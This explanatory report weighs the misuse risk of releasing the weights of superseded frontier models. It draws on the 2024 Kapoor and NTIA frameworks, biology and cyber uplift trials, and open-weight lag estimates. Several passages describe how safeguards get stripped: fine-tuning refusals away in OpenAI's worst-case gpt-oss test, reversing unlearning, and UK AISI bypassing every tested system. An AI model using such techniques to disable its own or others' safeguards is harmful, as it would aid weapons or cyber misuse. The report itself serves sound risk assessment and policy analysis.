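# Marginal Risk and the Misuse Case Against Releasing the Weights of Superseded Frontier Models

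## How the two 2024 frameworks define the added risk of open weights

A frontier model is superseded when its developer replaces it with a more capable one. The developer can keep selling access to the old model, withdraw it, or publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing has some appeal because the company now relies on the successor to compete, and outside researchers would keep a tool they know. But people who want to do harm could download the model too. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds over a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. Here, it depends on how far the release would help these people beyond what they can already get.

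Two documents from 2024 set out how to judge the added risk of open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), proposed a six-step analysis for any given kind of misuse. Five months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president. Both deal with open releases in general, so applying them to superseded models requires some inference.

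### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training on a huge number of examples, that determine what output it produces from an input. Many developers keep their models closed, which means the weights stay on the developer's servers and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues count such a model as open even if the developer publishes neither the training data nor the code and attaches a licence that forbids certain uses.

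They name five properties that set such models apart. Access is broader, even where the developer tries to limit it. Meta gave out its LLaMA weights in March 2023 only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, but the weights soon leaked. Users can customize the model further, by fine-tuning it (training it more on their own examples) or by compressing it. They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released. It can ask download sites to stop offering the file, but people can keep and share existing copies. The developer also does not see what anyone does with the model, although companies that host open-weight models for others could do some monitoring.

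For misuse, the added risk comes mostly from the loss of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Account monitoring and most filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies of the weights run elsewhere. Refusals trained into the model remain in the released weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can also get past a closed model's refusals with prompts, or fine-tune the model through the developer's own service. NTIA accepted this but still judged safeguards easier to remove when users have the weights, because the operator of a service can screen what users send and add safety examples to their fine-tuning data.

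A developer can shut off a closed model, but not one whose weights others have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. In comments that NTIA gathered for its report, the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) warned that developers cannot recall weights if new techniques later unlock a worrying capability. Some of a superseded model's unexpected capabilities will have been discovered while it was in use, but new techniques can still reveal others.

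### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk to society relative to a baseline, such as earlier technology or closed models. One can think of it as the harm expected if the weights are released minus the harm expected under the baseline. The researchers adapted their procedure for assessing it from threat modelling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system and how. Analysts apply the procedure separately to each kind of misuse.

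The analyst first defines the threat by naming the misuse, describing how someone would carry it out, and specifying who would do so, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different means. Researchers often group finding software flaws and creating malware under "cyber risk", but the two need separate analyses. The analyst then assesses the existing risk, meaning how much of the harm occurs without open-weight models. The next step is to assess the existing defenses, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing child abuse images.

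The analyst looks for evidence of marginal risk only at this point. If an open-weight model merely repeats biology that is on Wikipedia, it duplicates an existing risk. If mail filters catch phishing messages regardless of who or what wrote them, existing defenses already handle the threat. The risk is new if the model does something that earlier tools could not, or if it overwhelms defenders, as when police face more synthetic abuse images than they can investigate. The analyst can compare an open release with the world as it stands or with offering the same model as a closed service. The second comparison requires examining how well the service's safeguards hold up rather than presuming that they work. It suits a superseded model because the model was behind such safeguards while it was in service, and its developer should have some record of how well they worked.

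The analyst then asks how easily society could defend against any new risk. Defenses adapt, and models can help build them, for instance by detecting disinformation better. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will become to run. These assumptions matter more because a release can't be undone. A model that needs a rack of expensive chips today may run on modest equipment in a few years, when copies of it will still be in circulation.

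The authors then applied their procedure to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse they had found in the literature on open models: spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six. The biology study, by Gopal and colleagues, named a clear threat (untrained people obtaining and creating pandemic pathogens) but did not compare the models with what the internet offers or examine how easily users could get round the safeguards of closed models. They found only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, complete. Thiel and colleagues measured the existing level, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums they examined. They also traced most of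 the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, and reviewed the legal and technical defenses and their weaknesses.

Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete analysis can still be correct, and that the six studies alone do not show whether open-weight models add risk. The sample was small because they picked only one study per topic, and the test was demanding because they did not require the studies they picked to have compared open with closed models. It may also matter that several co-authors worked at organizations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, though the paper gives a reason for each score that readers can check.

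### Two cases with opposite answers

Kapoor and colleagues illustrated the six-step procedure by applying it to two kinds of misuse. For automated vulnerability detection, the search for exploitable flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk low. Attackers have long had tools for it, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing intrusions. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at the task with an open-weight model. When they showed a flawed piece of real code to ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open-weight one, both spotted the same memory error. This single demonstration illustrates the comparison they had in mind but doesn't measure the models' general ability.

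Even a closed service would have trouble policing this use, because a request to find flaws looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Defenders also benefit from language models. By early 2024, researchers had used them to widen the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had built them into its malware scanner. The finding of low marginal risk depends on the explicit assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense will not shift dramatically as models improve. The finding applies to the models of early 2024, and models have become considerably more capable since.

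For non-consensual intimate imagery, the paper did find that open weights add risk. The existing risk was already considerable. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and a Telegram bot running on cruder machine learning had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a specific person, and once someone shares that version, people without any skill can use it. Closed image services can enforce rules against such pictures, whereas users of open weights can easily get around them. The paper cites real incidents with real victims. It also found defense difficult. The models run on a phone or a laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible, and the remaining option is to act against versions tailored for abuse and the sites that distribute the images. Even if every future model had robust safeguards,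 people would continue to misuse the ones already released.

In both cases, the developer loses the ability to recall the model and monitor its use. The marginal risk differs because it also depends on whether older tools already enabled the misuse, whether a closed service could have prevented it, and whether defenders benefit from the release. So nobody can give a single figure for the marginal risk of publishing a superseded model. Its developer would need separate analyses for phishing, malware, and pathogens, and might get a different answer from each.

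Low answers to every question in the framework would not be enough to justify a release. Kapoor and colleagues state that their framework is not a complete one for release decisions, and they give three limits. First, it has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or to count what society loses when a developer does not release a model's weights. For example, developers regularly retire old closed models, and scientists can then no longer repeat the experiments they ran on them. Second, the framework covers only known kinds of misuse, not risks that nobody has yet thought of, and it also excludes scenarios in which AI systems take over. Third, it can show that several parties need to act together, such as a model developer and the social media platforms where images spread, but it cannot make them cooperate.

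### NTIA's three conditions

The government's report began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, held two public events and published its report in July. The order's definition covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, but a former frontier model would normally fall within it. NTIA found size a poor guide to capability, noting that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

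Kapoor and colleagues let the analyst choose the baseline. NTIA fixed three, and counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds all of them:

1. The risk is greater for models with widely available weights than for comparable closed models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or too weak to meet the order's definition.
3. It comes from weights that developers have yet to publish, over and above the weights already in circulation.

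For a superseded model, the comparison with closed models is rarely decisive. The successor may be stronger, but it has safeguards and monitoring that published weights lack, so some difference in risk nearly always remains. The added risk relative to search engines depends on what the old model can do, so it stays the same when the developer launches a better one. The added risk relative to weights already in circulation falls whenever another developer publishes the weights of a stronger model. After a delay, a release that would once have given everyone a new capability may therefore add very little.

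Whether a superseded model meets this condition depends on how it compares with the models that people can already download, rather than with its developer's newer ones. That comparison depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that this lag is four to seven months for cyber skills. If that is right, a company that replaces a model after three months and immediately releases its weights gives attackers new cyber capabilities, while one that waits a year probably does not.

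NTIA set the condition because nobody can "un-release" weights. A restriction therefore does the most good when it applies to models that are not yet out, and the agency held that this comparison matters chiefly for policies that restrict publication. It also applied the same conditions to benefits. If equally capable open-weight models already exist, releasing an old model adds little danger and, by the same reasoning, little new capability for honest users. The release still adds access to that particular model, which is most useful to scientists who want to repeat their experiments.

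NTIA wrote that the marginal test is meant to avoid rules that treat open-weight models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It warned that this does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model "as long as other equally unsafe systems already exist". The warning is in some tension with NTIA's own definition, because a model that merely equals what is already in circulation fails the last of the three conditions and so carries no marginal risk. The two are consistent if the conditions are used only to decide whether the government should forbid a release. A company deciding whether to release a model has more to consider and cannot cite NTIA's test as clearance.

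### Evidence after the fact, and the advice to monitor

NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results provide a baseline but cannot measure in advance what a future release will add. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after the models concerned, closed or open, have been released. A superseded model partly avoids this problem because it has existed for months as a closed model, and its developer, or testers the developer lets in, can examine it with the safeguards off before anyone publishes the weights. NTIA made a similar recommendation, to audit closed models that are more capable than the open-weight ones as an early sign of what open-weight models would later be able to do.

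The agency considered three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restriction could keep dangerous models from malicious users, but it would also hamper safety research and push talent abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept releasing weights. Accepting or promoting openness would leave the government poorly placed to notice a growing danger. NTIA chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In a fact sheet issued with the report, NTIA (2024) recommended watching for risks and refraining from restricting the weights of currently available systems.

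Monitoring meant collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set beforehand, and acting when a risk crossed one. The open-weight lag is central to this scheme. NTIA called it the "policymaking runway" because it is the time officials have between seeing a capability in a closed model and seeing it in one that anyone can download. An appendix shows how thresholds might work for weapons, using two indicators: how much training a person would need to build one with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could do it with supplies that a specialist shop sells without legal restriction, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, the government would do nothing. If an average person could do it despite heavy regulation of the materials, restricting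 the models would be the only option left. NTIA offered these thresholds as an illustration, and admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*. Three days later he signed a replacement that ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). The new order singles out two budget-office memoranda for revision and does not mention NTIA's report. It is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew the report or ever started the monitoring programme.

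Later policy has been more consistent with the advice against restriction. In July 2025, the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer" and assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models. This is close to promoting openness, which NTIA had declined to recommend a year earlier, although the plan also gives priority to national security assessments. In August, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, signalled opposition to export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

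Government interest in checking frontier models revived in 2026, when the White House drew up a voluntary vetting scheme after an executive order of 2 June on catastrophic AI risks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy, that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objected that a developer's decision to publish the weights gives no reason to test a model less. MacCarthy also rejected the argument that testing open-weight models is pointless because users can strip the safeguards afterwards, since users can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. The 2024 frameworks support a stronger reply, that evaluators should test the model as an attacker would have it, with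 the safeguards already removed. The reported scheme suits superseded models badly, because a developer may have submitted a model for vetting when it was new and closed, and the scheme would not require anyone to vet it again when the weights were released.

Congress has recently moved closer to the monitoring that NTIA proposed, though out of a different concern. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Its recommendations include identifying which models are in use and building an American alternative. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026).

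## What controlled tests show about biological and cyber misuse

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is an uplift study, an experiment that tests how much better people do at a task with a model than with baseline tools alone. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. The difference between the two groups' scores is the estimate of uplift.

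*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two other common tests: automated question sets, and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous behaviour. These measure what the model can do rather than what it adds for someone who could have searched the web. Uplift studies have weaknesses too. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so the volunteers write plans or practise on safer tasks. The groups tend to be small, so a study can easily miss a real effect. The models are also usually out of date by the time the results appear, though this matters less when the model being considered for release is itself superseded.

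A control group with only internet access provides a baseline without modern AI models, but real attackers can already download open-weight ones. If a model gives no uplift over web search, releasing it should add little risk on any baseline. If it does give uplift, the study can't show whether existing open-weight models would have helped just as much.

### Written plans and computer tasks

When NTIA wrote its report, the two main experiments on biology were from early 2024. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly across 15 teams (p = 0.64). If the models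 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The models dated from summer 2023. The teams used public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the result is a poor guide to a model without its safeguards.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI avoided that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that was less prone to refuse. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave the model to half of the biologists and half of the students. On a ten-point scale, the accuracy of answers rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The increases were not statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as at most a mild uplift. With only about 25 people in each group, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

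Models improved quickly after that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. They had 57 people work on biology problems at a computer, with or without models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. With the models, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself roughly tripled, from about 5% to 17%, although the paper's abstract gives the result as "4.16× more accurate".

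That is still a large effect. On three of the four question sets that experts also attempted, the novices with models beat the experts. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilful users might gain more. The study was only partly randomized, because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar result for laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people with only the internet.

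Gupta and colleagues, working mainly at Amazon, found less uplift in a larger study of attack planning. They had 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology, write plans with or without an unnamed model that was not yet public. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers found no material uplift in biology, but their threshold was high. They counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

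The model exceeded the bar for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained it further, updated its content moderation, and found in a retest that it no longer exceeded the bar. That result would be little reassurance if Amazon later published the weights, since users could bypass both measures.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help people carry out a plan in the laboratory. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers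 that normally screen for dangerous content.

Few people in either group completed the core tasks: 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the group with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from moderate hindrance to substantial help.

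The trial was less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between these results and those on the computer tasks. Models gave them usable instructions for routine procedures but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The researchers also provided the laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They caution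 against treating their results as a worst case for frontier models.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five who used OpenAI's o1 model completed a three-day task with bacteria at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who didn't use it. The groups were too small to establish an effect, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. UK AISI mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help and those who used it more did better, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used a model and whether they succeeded.

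Neither of the two published trials included trained biologists, who may gain more because they can spot a model's mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, reports a written exercise in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI models and 0.37 without, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Publishing a model from mid-2025 would probably give novices modest practical help at most, but the evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for experts or for models from 2026.

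### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

None of these studies compared a model with the open-weight models that people could already download. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

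The researchers first reduced the model's refusals to near zero, with little loss of general ability. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the modified version exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. A developer who tested only the version it planned to release would have missed this capability.

The researchers then compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Modified gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

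The testers also compared modified gpt-oss with a post-AI baseline, meaning the most risk-enabling models already available. Here, those were the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Modified gpt-oss matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, was slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at spotting errors in protocols, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. It clearly beat all three on a new set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The modified model scored below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and every model, including o3, scored 0% in simulated networks unless the testers gave hints.

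Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, as did the company's analysis of likely threats and safeguards. Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if each added little.

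This is the closest existing template for testing a superseded model. Before a release, the developer could repeat the exercise with the best open-weight models then available as the baseline. The comparison with a closed model would need to change, because a superseded model would nearly always be weaker than the developer's own newer model and so would nearly always pass.

Wallace and colleagues also used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most help an attacker could get by tricking the public version. In effect, this assumes that a closed model's safeguards give no protection. UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but an expert needed 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. When safeguards take that long to bypass, comparing an open release with an unguarded closed model makes the release look safer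 than it is.

The comparison with open-weight rivals probably errs in the other direction, because the researchers did not give those models the same extra training. The study could have missed risks for other reasons. The researchers used fairly simple software around the model, and later tools may get more out of the same weights. They tested only biology and cyber, whereas Amazon's one clear finding of uplift was in radiological planning. No people took part, so the scores measure the model's answers rather than what a person could do with them. Many former frontier models can process images, but gpt-oss can't, so the study did not test troubleshooting from laboratory photographs. UK AISI found that models first outperformed experts at this in mid-2025.

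### Cyber capabilities since 2024

The evidence on cyber misuse has changed more than the evidence on biology. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk for finding software flaws. According to UK AISI, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks at the end of 2023. By late 2025 the best completed half, and one had completed some tasks that normally require ten years' experience.

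In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The 2024 finding was about detecting flaws. A working exploit is more directly useful to an attacker, so the argument that defenders would benefit too is weaker here. Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview with newer Mythos models, so the question of releasing a superseded model's weights now applies to it.

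Governments have begun to test how close open-weight models are to that level. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights came out. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts the model significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills.

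TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20. The agencies tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards off, which is closer to how an attacker would have them if their weights were released. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3, so their overall estimate of its ability is less certain.

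Open-weight models compare much better with older closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes UK AISI tests in which GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched earlier closed systems on specific cyber tasks and in simulated networks. Publishing the weights of a superseded model would give attackers little they can't already download if the model is one of those earlier systems. But a July 2026 release of one of the models that succeeded on half of the browser tasks would have given them a capability that Kimi K3 did not offer. These tests measure how models perform alone, not how much they help a person who already has hacking tools.

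### Which safeguards survive release

SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. UK AISI reports that trained refusals are easy to remove, so much of this difference in refusals could disappear if Anthropic published the weights of Opus 4.7.

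Some developers have tried to go further with "unlearning", training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. The report calls it more robust to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

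In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view with more qualifications. Filtering training data seems to give lasting protection when developers remove whole fields of science, but not when they remove narrow topics or try to prevent a general tendency such as toxic language. One method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents. It is unclear whether filtering can work for cyber, because attackers and defenders rely on much the same knowledge. O'Brien, a co-author of this review, led one of the main experiments in favour of filtering.

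The gpt-oss study suggests that filtering training data may not make a model worse at biology. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. Yet compared with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Most of the improvement in biology from the worst-case training came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser, which also lets a model look up some of what a filter kept out of its training.

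A superseded model has this protection only if its developer filtered the data before training it. Some closed models do have it. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4o, for example, and reused those filters for gpt-oss. But a company that expects to keep a model behind its own monitoring has less reason to filter heavily, because filtering can make the model less useful to paying customers. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, so outsiders may be unable to check. A developer can't easily add the protection later, because retraining on filtered data would produce a different model, which couldn't be used to repeat old experiments.

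## What has been observed about catching up and misuse after release

Under NTIA's third condition, the added risk of publishing a superseded model depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways, with different results.

### How researchers measure the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as each major open-weight model and the day that open-weight model came out. It uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368.

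When Moonshot published those weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because nobody published a better open-weight model. The figure therefore depends partly on when in the release cycle someone measures it. The lag at release also varies a good deal between models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

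Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, to smooth out the effect of the release cycle, and found an average lag of four months. Its test for catching up was lenient: it refitted its capability index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's capability to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

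Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at 4.4 months, using a different kind of data. It draws on METR's estimates of the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

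These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. Part of the difference could come from faulty setups at the outside companies that host open-weight models for private tests, which would lower those models' scores. But if developers tune open-weight models to public tests, a superseded closed model stays ahead for longer than public benchmarks suggest.

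All these methods measure gaps that open-weight developers have already closed, but a company deciding whether to release its old model needs to forecast when someone will match it.

### Why an average can mislead about hacking and biology

A general index combines many skills, so it can understate the gap between two models on the skill that matters for misuse if they are level on most of the others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of one set of competition mathematics problems and the closed Claude Mythos Preview solved 99.5%. On a test of exploit development, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%.

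The general lag can also overstate the lag in a particular skill. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as a closed model from six months earlier (December 2025), but about as good at cyber tasks as one from four months earlier (February 2026).

Kimi K3 seems to be the reverse case. Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. Moonshot planned to publish them by 27 July, and 95 days before that is 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 is the model that Kimi K3 matched overall, Kimi K3 was still worse at hacking. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on exploit development in CAISI's assessment, and Kimi K3 scored 32% in the later joint test. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score also differed slightly between the two assessments. In a simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on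 average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Two groups have estimated a separate lag for cyber. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month range reflects the type of task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, narrow problems, but in simulated networks it only matched one from nearly seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. It isn't clear whether the gap widened over the summer or the estimates differ because the two groups used different tests.

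There is less evidence for biology. CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. SecureBio now publishes biology scores for models from nine companies, which could support a separate estimate. No one has made that estimate yet, so applying the four-month average to pathogens is a guess.

### A worked example with invented dates

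Suppose a developer releases a closed model, A, on day 0 and supersedes it with a better closed model, B, on day 60. On day 95 another company publishes the weights of model C, which is assumed for now to match A at every kind of misuse. These dates are invented. A's developer could publish its weights on day 60 or on day 200.

| Baseline | Release on day 60 | Release on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Adds whatever help A gives beyond searching | Adds the same |
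| Closed successor, B | A is less capable, but users can strip its safeguards | The same, unless B's safeguards have become stronger or weaker |
| Best open-weight model | Adds a capability that nobody can yet download | Adds little, because C has been out for 105 days |

On day 60 the developer has superseded A, but no open-weight model has matched it. Releasing A then would give attackers its capability 35 days early. The developer cannot know the size of this head start on day 60, because C does not exist yet. If the lag could fall anywhere in Raschka's range of 64 to 175 days, the head start could be anywhere from 4 to 115 days.

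This risk remains even though B exists, because only attackers who can reliably get past B's safeguards can fully substitute B for A. A is less capable than B but could still be the most dangerous model that anyone can download.

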